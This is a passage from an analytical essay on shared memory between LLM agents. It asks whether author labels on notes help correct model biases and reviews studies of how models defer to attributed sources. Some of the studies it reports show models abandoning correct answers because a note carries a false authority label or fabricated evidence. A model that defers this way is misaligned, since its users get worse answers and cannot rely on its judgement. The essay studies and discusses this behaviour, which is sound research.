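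Pairing Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3-8B gives better evidence that a different model helps. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.8 on MATH500 with their shared memory, compared with 58.4 when it learned only from comparing its own attempts. Llama-3-8B was weaker on all four benchmarks, so a stronger partner can't explain this gain. Llama-3-8B, however, scored 30.4 with the shared memory and 29.2 with ordinary notes from its own attempts, a difference of only six questions out of 500.

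Chang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MBPP with different rules for choosing the preferred attempt. Its accuracy was 57.6% with the normal rule, 52.9% with the preferred and unpreferred attempts swapped, 50.2% with a random choice, and 47.9% without memory. Choosing the better attempt therefore seems to matter, but the results don't form a clear pattern. With two models, a random choice matches the normal order half the time and the swapped order the other half, so one would expect its score to be near 55%, between the other two. Inconsistent choices may do extra harm, or the differences may partly be chance, since the score without memory had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over three runs.

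Buffer of Thoughts, an earlier method that stores reusable solution templates without comparing models, also reached MemCollab's MBPP score of 57.6% with the same reader.

### Does the comparison remove bias?

Chang and colleagues argue that comparing two models' attempts keeps what the task requires and suppresses what is peculiar to each model. Their argument is most plausible when one attempt succeeds and the other fails because of a specific mistake, as in the probability problem. But the system writes rules for every training problem, including those that both models solve.

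Such cases must be common on GSM8K. Without memory, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.4% of the test problems and the 32B model solved 93.0%, so at least 78.4% of the problems must have been solved by both models. If the training problems are similar, more than three quarters of the comparisons are between two correct attempts. The differences between these attempts didn't affect whether the answer was right. Yet the system always treats the 32B model's attempt as the better one, so a rule may make the reader follow that model's way of working and avoid an equally good alternative.

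MATH500 is harder, but it may have the same weakness. If the 7B model solved only problems that the 32B model also solved, then both succeeded on 52.2% of the problems and both failed on 36.2%. There would be a success to compare with a failure on only the remaining 11.6%. The true share is probably higher, because the smaller model may have solved some problems that the larger one didn't. When both fail, the preferred attempt can pass on the larger model's mistake as something to enforce.

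In terms of the equation, comparing the two attempts shows how the models' biases differ, and MemCollab usually resolves the difference in favour of the stronger model. This may be sensible, since the stronger model is right more often, but it doesn't make the rule neutral. If the stronger model also writes the rule, it can add its own preference or omission.

The comparison gives no reason to remove a habit that both models share, because the habit doesn't show up as a difference. If both models load NumPy for tasks that don't need it, the comparison won't produce a rule against it. A shared habit can even become a rule. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, about whether a triangle can exist, both attempts set up the triangle inequalities before solving them, and the resulting rule is to do the same. This is good mathematics, but the comparison can't establish that, and a shared bad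 habit could enter the memory in the same way.

### What MemCollab's labels do

MemCollab's labels identify the models that attempted the task, not the model that wrote the rules, so they are strictly actor labels rather than author labels. In most of the experiments, the labels also can't have affected what the reader received.

Suppose only models A and B contribute to a memory. Every rule then has A on one label and B on the other. In the method's main description, the filter keeps a rule if either label matches the reader, so A and B both receive every rule that suits the task. A filter that ignored the labels would return the same rules, so the gains in the table above are not evidence that labels help.

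A third model, C, would create the opposite problem if it read the memory without having contributed to it. No label would carry its name, so the filter would remove everything. C would have to attempt the training tasks before it could benefit from the other models' experience.

The filter could have made a difference in only one reported experiment, in which all three models contributed to a memory for MATH500. When the 32B model's attempt at a problem is preferred, that problem produces one comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and one with Llama-3-8B. The filter gives each smaller model only the comparisons that involve it, which are roughly those it had when it shared a memory with the 32B model alone. The smaller models' scores therefore hardly changed, with Qwen2.5-7B going from 67.0 to 66.8 and Llama-3-8B from 42.4 to 43.2. The 32B model received both sets of comparisons, and its score rose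 from 73.8 to 75.0.

Chang and colleagues take the stable scores as a sign that an extra model doesn't interfere with the others. The filter may have kept the scores stable, or the extra rules may have been harmless without it. Running the same memory with the filter off would distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test. Their comparison of retrieval methods covers only the use of task categories.

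The appendix also describes a different filter, in which each rule has a single label naming the model whose failure it addresses, and only that model receives the rule. Under this filter, the 32B model would lose most of the rules, because it would receive only those from problems where it failed and the other model succeeded. It is unclear whether a successful model should also read the rules that its own success produced, since they might reinforce a sound method or an unnecessary habit.

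### Rewriting for the writer and the reader

Yang and colleagues' Rosetta Memory rewrites notes instead of filtering them. Two small language models, called operators, sit between the agents and the memory. The write operator takes an agent's observations, its actions and a profile of its model, and produces an entry. Before another model takes over, the read operator uses a profile of that model to turn the entries into text for its prompt.

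A profile contains the model's name, a short description, and information such as its family, size and preferred reading style. Another network turns the profile into a list of 256 numbers, which the system converts into eight vectors. Each operator processes these vectors as if they were extra words at the start of its input.

For the question about the two film directors, the write operator combined one model's unfinished note with the retrieved evidence into an entry that listed both films, their directors and the directors' birth years. The entry left out the note's plan to look up the missing year and didn't state the answer. The read operator then presented the same facts from this entry as a terse list for GPT-5.4-nano, a table for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a chain of steps for a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

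Yang and colleagues ran ten full attempts per question, with different models taking different steps. They kept the 30% that scored best and trained the operators to reproduce the entries and prompts from those attempts. They also measured how much each model improved over a baseline of reading all the accumulated notes, and used the models that improved least more often in training. The correct answers therefore supplied the outside information that the notes lacked.

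The next table shows what happened when they removed parts of the system. The scores are F1, averaged over four runs.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.8 | 61.0 | 34.2 |
| Same profile for every model | 46.0 | 47.0 | 22.6 |
| No write operator | 45.5 | 47.9 | 25.1 |
| No read operator | 60.4 | 49.0 | 27.2 |
| Accumulated notes, no operators | 53.1 | 41.3 | 21.5 |

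Replacing all the profiles with a single shared one lowered performance by 11.6 to 19.8 points. Because this removed information about both the writer and the reader, the whole loss could come from not knowing who would read the note, so the result doesn't show that recording the author helps. To measure what the writer's profile contributes, Yang and colleagues would have had to remove it while keeping the reader's.

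The versions with only one operator provide weak evidence. Without the read operator, the system has the writer's identity but can't adapt the text to the reader, and it scored 60.4 on HotpotQA. Without the write operator, it has the reader's identity but works from unprocessed notes, and it scored 45.5. On the other two datasets, the two versions scored within about two points of each other. The gap on HotpotQA may be because tidying notes before storing them helps, whoever wrote them.

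It is also strange that the version with a shared profile scored seven points lower on HotpotQA than accumulated notes with no operators. Missing information shouldn't make rewriting worse than no rewriting, unless the operators had learned to depend on that information. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the operators for this comparison. If they trained them with real profiles and then swapped in a shared one, the drop would show how much these particular operators relied on profiles. Operators trained without profiles from the start might do considerably better.

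The test sets contained 159, 67 and 62 questions, so the loss on HotpotQA is more certain than the other two.

Other results suggest that much of the benefit has little to do with who wrote the memory. Yang and colleagues added irrelevant, outdated or contradictory facts to a memory of correct evidence, then compared readers that saw the memory directly with readers that saw the read operator's version. The operator raised average F1 by 4.4 to 21.0 points, depending on the reader and the dataset. It had no model's writing habits to correct in this test. It helped by selecting and rearranging the evidence, and it probably does the same with notes that models write.

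The operators also worked with six models they hadn't encountered in training, given only a profile of each. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the system beat two other memory methods no matter how many of the original models Yang and colleagues replaced with new ones. Since the operators couldn't have learned anything specific about the new models in training, they must have relied on the descriptions in the profiles, which a bare author label would lack, or on rewriting that suits most models.

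Rewriting has its own risks. Yang and colleagues observed that the write operator sometimes preserved the original model's uncertainty or copied its final answer into the memory, and that the read operator sometimes deleted a fact that a weaker reader needed. Rosetta Memory improved the worst result across three sequences of models for four of six readers on HotpotQA and three of six on 2WikiMultihopQA. These counts are uncertain because each dataset had only 34 questions, but the system evidently doesn't protect every reader from a bad combination of models. The results also concern working notes rather than general lessons.

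### Pooling several sources

Another approach is to combine several models' experience and hope that their biases cancel, although this can't remove a bias they share.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (June 2026) reports a large benefit from pooling attempts by several models. The study tested skills on workplace tasks such as editing documents and querying databases. When other models used them, the pooled skills reached 73.1% accuracy, while skills based on a single model's attempts reached 36.0% to 59.4%. The study limited the number of attempts in each run, so the pooled skills were not simply based on more material.

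The agent that uses a pooled skill doesn't need an author label, but the people who assemble the pool need to know which model produced each attempt. Otherwise, they could end up with 90% of their material from one model without noticing.

Cancelling biases is only one explanation for the result. Pooled attempts may also contain a wider range of mistakes to warn about, which would fit the study's finding that weaker models were better sources. Preferences in a skill also can't be averaged like numbers. If two models prefer library X and two prefer library Y, the writer may choose one, include both or invent a rule for deciding between them.

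Pooling attempts also doesn't remove the writer's influence. In a separate test in the study, three coding agents and a simple script each rewrote the same spreadsheet skill using attempts at five tasks. GPT-oss-120B then scored between 56.1% and 68.2% depending on which version it used, though with only three test tasks this range could be mostly chance.

Pooling models also doesn't help if the skill's users want different things. The study developed one skill for handling PDF files on tasks for project managers, who often need summaries, and another on tasks for data scientists, who need to extract data. Each skill improved results in its own role, by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other role. The models' errors can't cancel out around a single best recommendation because the two roles need different ones.

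### Testing each entry on its reader

A test on the intended reader avoids the need to separate truth from bias, because it measures the effect of the entire entry. SkillGen, the system by Ma and colleagues, has a test of this kind, which they call a verification gate. An agent attempts the same tasks with and without a skill. A repair is a task that it fails without the skill and completes with it. A regression is the reverse. The system counts

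*G* = repairs − regressions

and accepts the skill only if *G* reaches a threshold of at least one. The threshold can also rise with the number of tasks. If a skill repairs nine tasks out of 50 and breaks four, *G* is five, a gain of ten percentage points. If the skill fails the test, the agent works without it.

Counting regressions matters because a list of repaired failures can make a harmful skill look useful. Ma and colleagues had a model revise each skill over several rounds, and the revisions often made it worse. After eight rounds, the latest version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1.

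The second figure is too optimistic, because it comes from the same tasks that Ma and colleagues used to pick the best version. Suppose a useless skill changes the outcome of ten tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a repair or a regression. The skill has a 38% chance of passing the lowest threshold, which is one net repair. If the system tries eight such skills and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%, assuming the results are independent. A higher threshold and a final test on new tasks would both help.

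Ma and colleagues did run such a final test, with eight models and ten sets of tasks. Accuracy improved in 50 of the 80 combinations, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. In some of the unchanged combinations, the gate had presumably rejected the skill. The five losses show that a skill can pass on one set of tasks and still overgeneralise on another.

A skill that passes with one model can still harm another, so a company has to repeat the test for each reader and after each change of model. Testing 200 notes on three readers, with 20 tasks per note, takes 12,000 attempts, not counting the attempts without notes.

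Author labels could make testing more efficient. If 12 of the 20 notes by model A that the company has tested made the cheaper model worse, the company should test A's remaining notes next. An engineer could also withhold those notes until they are tested. The label would help predict the test results, but the results would still determine what happens to each note.

### Preferences that no score detects

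Testing detects only effects that the score measures. Suppose the date note reads "Some offices put the day first; use library X." The first half prevents several failed imports, so the whole note passes the test, including the advice about library X. If other libraries would do equally well, that advice never causes a failure. The company may still care, because its programmers now have to maintain code that uses an unfamiliar library.

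Automated tests miss many such effects. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* lists readable code, users' preferences and robustness in unusual cases among the qualities its tests don't capture. Pooling memories from several models doesn't reliably remove a model's preferences either. It may weaken one model's preference for library X, but if most models share that preference, pooling will make the recommendation look better supported.

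MemCollab can work without correct answers if a model chooses the preferred attempt. On ASQA, a set of open-ended questions, Chang and colleagues let the agent's own model choose, and scores rose from 15.4 to 21.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 15.9 to 33.3 for the 32B model. But the rules then enforce whatever the choosing model tends to favor, so the comparison may strengthen an existing preference for long answers or a particular library.

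A company can also correct for the author without a label by deleting the recommendation from the note and testing the shorter version. If the reader does just as well with "Some offices put the day first", the company can leave the choice of library open. This works for a named tool that an engineer can recognise as optional. It is harder with a standard such as how much checking is enough, because a reader given the shorter note may save time but miss errors that the test doesn't contain.

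Notes labelled by model can reveal a model's preference even when no score exists. If one model recommends library X far more often than another on the same trajectories, a person can review that choice. The comparison can't show which rate is more reasonable, but neither pooling nor a pass mark would draw attention to the difference.

### An experiment on the label alone

Testing whether author labels improve a correction would require changing only the labels. Four models from different companies could each write notes from the same trajectories under the same instructions, so that the notes differed only because of the writer and chance. A correction system would then choose or rewrite notes for each reader.

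The experimenter would build three versions of this system: one with correct author labels, one with no labels, and one with the labels shuffled among the notes. All three would have the same notes and the same information about the reader, and the reader would never see a label. The experimenter would train each version separately, so that the one without labels wasn't just a system with a missing part, as may have happened with Rosetta Memory.

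The unlabelled version might do well because the wording of a note often reveals its author. In that case, the label would add little even if author effects were large. The shuffled labels would show whether the labelled version benefits from information about authorship or only from having an extra input. To study the actor's influence instead, the experimenter could keep the writer fixed and vary the model that attempts the tasks.

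One group of notes should contain a known bias. For example, the experimenter could instruct one writer to recommend library X whenever several libraries would work. If the version with correct labels couldn't correct even this known bias, its failure to improve the other notes would not show that their authors didn't influence them.

The tests should use new tasks and new notes by the same four writers. They should measure how often the reader succeeds and, separately, which library it chooses when several would work. They should also use many more tasks than Yang and colleagues' largest test set, which had 159. If two versions lead to different outcomes on 20% of the tasks, it takes about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in success rate.

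A fourth version should ignore authors and use the same amount of compute to test notes with the reader. A company could do this without labels, so labels would be justified only if the labelled system did better with the same compute or detected preferences that the tests miss.

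## Whether the reading model should see who wrote a note

Storing a writer's name and showing it to the reading model are separate decisions. Retrieval rules and auditors can use the name while the reader's prompt contains only the note.

A name in the prompt becomes part of what the model responds to. If the name is wrong, or the model responds badly to it, the error directly affects the model's work on the task.

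A prompt that leaves out the author's name can still imply who wrote the notes. If another model wrote them, ReasoningBank's phrase "that I accumulated" is in effect a false author label. A system that hides the author should use a neutral phrase such as "notes from earlier tasks".

### What the reader would have to do with the name

The argument for showing the name is that people correct for the source of what they hear. If a builder promises to finish in ten days, a customer who knows that the builder always underestimates might plan for fifteen.

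The right correction depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a note claims that an office puts the month first in dates, but the cheaper model estimates from the file alone that day-first is three times as likely. If the writer is right about such things 70% of the time, the note multiplies the odds of month-first by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, and day-first remains slightly more likely. If the writer is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9, and month-first becomes three times as likely as day-first, so the reader should switch to month-first.

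The writer's name helps only if the reading model can infer roughly how reliable the writer is, and then adjusts its trust in the note in the right direction and by the right amount. That inference is difficult because a model can't have learned in training how good a later model's notes are.

Even people need feedback to judge how much to rely on a source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback on whether the advice was right matched their reliance on language models to the models' reliability, but they didn't do this with advice from other people. A model that reads a note in a fresh task has no history with the writer unless the system supplies one.

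### The same claim from different sources

Experimenters can test how models adjust by keeping a claim the same and changing only its stated source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. Each prompt included a statement that a number of friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. That answer was right half the time for every type of source.

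When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed them 36.5% of the time if they were labeled as experts and 16.0% of the time if they were labeled as other language models. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Sources labeled as friends had about as much influence as those labeled as language models. The models couldn't have known that these experts were no more accurate than chance, so the experiment shows that labels influence the models' answers, but not that deferring to an expert was a mistake.

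Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested newer models on multiple-choice questions, with extended reasoning turned off where possible. They asked each question alone, then again with a sentence attributing one fixed wrong option to a source. Some of these sentences gave only the source's reliability, such as "a source that is correct 90% of the time". The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that switched to the wrong option.

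| Model | Expert | Majority | Student | Another AI | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma, and to a lesser extent Claude, appropriately followed the source more often when its stated reliability rose. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly adjusted. GPT-5.4's low rates of following the source aren't clearly good, because it answered only 46% of the questions correctly alone, and a source that is right 90% of the time deserves more weight than GPT-5.4 gave it. All four models followed a source described only as a "subject expert" more often than one with a stated reliability of 90%, although the difference was small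 for Gemma.

An authoritative label can still be useful if the source is usually right. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 84.9% when the expert's answer was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. For the majority, the figures were 73.8% and 44.6%. If the claims are right with probability *q*, calling the source an expert rather than a majority raises accuracy only when

84.9*q* + 30.0(1 − *q*) > 73.8*q* + 44.6(1 − *q*),

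which requires *q* to be above about 57%. By the same logic, a label that makes a reader follow notes more closely helps with good notes and does damage with bad ones.

Results for one reading model do not reliably predict results for another. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites a comparison of 14 models in which claims of expertise barely mattered. It also cites an experiment in which a note about a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

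Labels may have more influence when nothing contradicts the claim. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models saw answers from several peers. When every peer was wrong, adding authority labels raised the models' score for endorsing false answers from 0.255 to 0.397. The labels had almost no effect when the peers were all correct or when they disagreed. This matters for memory because a reader may receive a single note on a subject, or several notes that repeat one author's mistake.

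A familiar source name can influence a model's choice more than the text does. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly small models. In one experiment, models chose among three news articles on each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose, and an instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect.

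But Khan and colleagues also found that models sensibly adjusted their preference for a source to the topic. In paired comparisons, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. Models can evidently learn what a well-known source is good at, but they are unlikely to have learned this about a model version released a few months ago.

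### "Mine" and "another model's"

If the reading model has little information about other models, an author label may only distinguish its own notes from everyone else's. Experiments with such labels have produced conflicting results on whether models favor their own notes or others'.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave twelve open-weight models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. This fell to 6.9% when labels identified the peers as GPT models and the reader as a member of another family. It rose to 16.4% when the peers belonged to the reader's own family, but this rise wasn't statistically significant.

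Resisting a wrong answer is good, but the models may have resisted for a bad reason. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the reader to "Group Blue" and the peers to "Group Green", the rate fell even further, to 4.2%. The group colours were unrelated to accuracy, so a reader that weighed evidence properly would have ignored them. A reader that discounts outsiders this way may also reject their correct answers.

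Conformity to the wrong answer even rose, from 16.7% to 21.4% averaged over several kinds of group, when the reader's own group gave that answer and one peer from the other group gave the right one. In a memory bank, a good note labelled with a rival model's name might similarly strengthen a reader's trust in its own family's bad notes. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering, so agents that reason may be less vulnerable.

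In debates between models, the bias usually favours the other side. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had several copies of one model answer a question, see a peer's answer and then answer again. They looked at cases where an agent and its peer disagreed, and subtracted the rate at which agents kept their own answer from the rate at which they adopted the peer's. In their model of the debate, this difference is

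Δ = [(*a*ₚ − *a*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)] / total weight.

The *a* terms measure how strongly the agent already favoured the peer's answer and its own, and the *w* terms are the extra weight each answer gets once the agent sees it. If the prompt doesn't reveal which answer is the agent's own, the two *w* terms should be equal. Because the agents are copies of the same model, the *a* terms should also cancel on average, leaving Δ near zero.

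On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a difference (Δ) of 0.608. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels showing which model gave each answer, Δ fell to 0.024. With labels, models favoured the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. Removing the labels didn't always eliminate the bias, as the theory predicts it should. On the medical questions, Llama-8B's Δ went from 0.151 to −0.157, a bias about as large towards its own answers.

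Anonymity made Qwen2.5-32B give up a correct answer for its peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but it also made the model replace a wrong answer with its peer's correct one 14.9% less often. These are relative reductions, so they don't by themselves establish a net gain. But the model had been deferring to its peer in most disagreements, so it must often have given up correct answers, and anonymity probably did produce a net gain.

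When a model judges text, a label showing who wrote it can lead the model to favour its own work. Research on self-preference expanded in 2024, when Panickssery and colleagues reported that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later work questioned how much of this was bias. One 2026 analysis attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty with hard cases.

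Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of the label separately from the effect of the text. Ten recent models each picked 20 of 200 prewritten story ideas, 30 times, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

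Chae and colleagues then labeled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while its true origin made no difference. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

Real model names have reputations. According to Chae and colleagues, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name "Claude" raised scores from three commercial judges and the name "Gemini" lowered them. As a result, Gemini gave lower scores to work that carried its own name.

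In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) also used the names of real models. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. They rated each statement under ten conditions, some of which falsely attributed it to a named model. Agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge when the source was hidden. Three of the four models agreed less with statements that the prompt credited to them.

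Some effects of attribution were much larger. Crediting statements on international politics to "a person from China" reduced DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 24.43 percentage points. In one case, the model's agreement with a Grok 2 statement favouring Taiwan's independence fell from 50% to 0% when Germani and Spitale falsely credited the statement to DeepSeek. Its response cited a contradiction with the One-China policy. The label seems to have changed which positions the model treated as appropriate for the author, and that has nothing to do with the author's reliability.

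A company therefore can't apply one standard correction for how reading models respond to the labels "mine" and "another model's". The direction of the effect may depend on whether the model is revising an answer or giving a score, and perhaps on which model it is.

### Notes credited to a stronger or weaker model

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a reading model is more likely to follow a memory note when the note is credited, truly or falsely, to a stronger model than when the same note is credited to a weaker one.

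The nearest evidence comes from *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), which paired GPT-3.5-turbo with the stronger GPT-4.1-nano and gave them descriptions of their status. With equal status, the weaker model deferred 34 percentage points more often than in pairings of equally capable models, a larger effect than status descriptions had by themselves. When the stronger model also had higher status, it deferred 37.1% of the time instead of 75.7%, while the weaker model's rate hardly changed. When the weaker model had higher status, both deferred about 75% of the time.

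If notes work the same way, a weak model may follow a strong model's note closely with or without a label. The label would matter more to a strong model reading a weak model's note, because it might dismiss the note. Dismissing it would have protected Gemini from the small model's spreadsheet skill, but would be a mistake with the skills that Ma and colleagues built from weak models' attempts, since those skills were often the most useful. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) also found high-status agents more persuasive, though the effect can shrink with the size of the model.

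*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) gives seven models the same memory with its source in the wording, in a separate label, in both, or with only a general warning. A direct test could adapt this design by using labels that name a strong model, a weak model, or no model, instead of describing the source's role. Half of the notes should contain bad advice, because if all the notes were good, a reading model that follows every note from a strong model would look well calibrated.

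### Hiding the name when the style remains

Hiding the name may work even though trained classifiers can often recognise an author's style, because that style may have no effect on a model doing a task. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The judges still didn't favour their own selections until a label identified them.

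Those selections contained none of the models' own wording, so the result may understate the effect of style. The statements that Germani and Spitale used kept the models' wording. Without labels, Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements than with other models' statements, and Grok 2 treated all the writers about the same. Hiding names may therefore leave a small bias in some reading models. The main debates by Choi and colleagues can't show whether it does, because they used copies of one model, which share a style.

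The objection also weakens the case for showing the name. If the reading model already recognises the author, the label adds no information, but it may still sway the model's judgement, as false labels did in these experiments.

### Four ways to present the date note

The company could place any of these lines above "Date parsing failed; use library X, rewrite the parser, then check":

| What the reader sees | Line in the prompt |
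|---|---|
| No author | Note from an earlier task. |
| Author's name | Written by strong-model-2026-02-10. |
| Measured reliability | This writer's notes on file imports helped you in 14 of 20 trials. |
| Evidence | Based on one import of files from Leeds and Boston, which used different date orders. No other library tried. Result checked by comparing ambiguous dates with order numbers. |

Naming the strong model as the writer does little for this note because its main fault is that it omits information about the order numbers. The name may lead the reading model to follow the three instructions more faithfully or to ignore the note, but either way it still has no information about what to check. Even an unfamiliar name could make the note more persuasive, since all the models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) preferred information with a source to information without one, although the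 sources were invented.

If the company still shows the reading model who wrote a note, it could wait until that model has drafted its own plan. *Position Matters More Than Channel* cites a 2026 study in which fabricated sources made models more likely to give in if the sources appeared with the question, and less likely if the sources appeared after the model had answered.

A measured reliability at least gives the reading model the quantity it needs, but 14 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Reading models also differ in how well they use such information. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios where the model had to decide whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. The probabilities and costs were known, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each of three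 stages. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

Many of the errors came from choosing the wrong amount. In 36 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the evidence or the rules behind it, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed its decision when it should have and kept it otherwise, but it made the best choice in both scenarios in only 31 pairs. In one pair, it correctly moved to a safer contract after its partner failed, but it bought more protection than it needed both before and after. In a smaller test, giving models the exact probabilities corrected some errors and introduced others.

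The company may not need the reader's judgement here, because the system can withhold a writer's notes if they usually harm this reader. Showing the number makes more sense when the reader has information that the system lacks, such as the fact that every date in the current file is unambiguous.

Only the evidence line reveals the missing check. It also shows that library X was merely the first thing the strong model tried. A reader with access to the files can verify the date orders itself.

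However, the line must distinguish what someone checked from what a model concluded. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that infers from a half-finished conversation that a customer has an enterprise plan, then stores the guess. Four days later, the note reads like the result of a lookup. Wrong evidence can also be harder to correct than a wrong claim. In another study cited by *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a false derivation in the prompt made models less likely to accept a correct answer afterwards.

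Some reading models will also make less use of the evidence than others. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) gave two models the same stored memories. With the best of six memory systems, Gemini scored 88.4 and Qwen3-32B scored 72.8. Qwen3-32B was worse at identifying sources and conflicts. For a cheap model like Qwen3-32B, the company should write the comparison with the order numbers into the note as an instruction and keep the strong model's name in the log.
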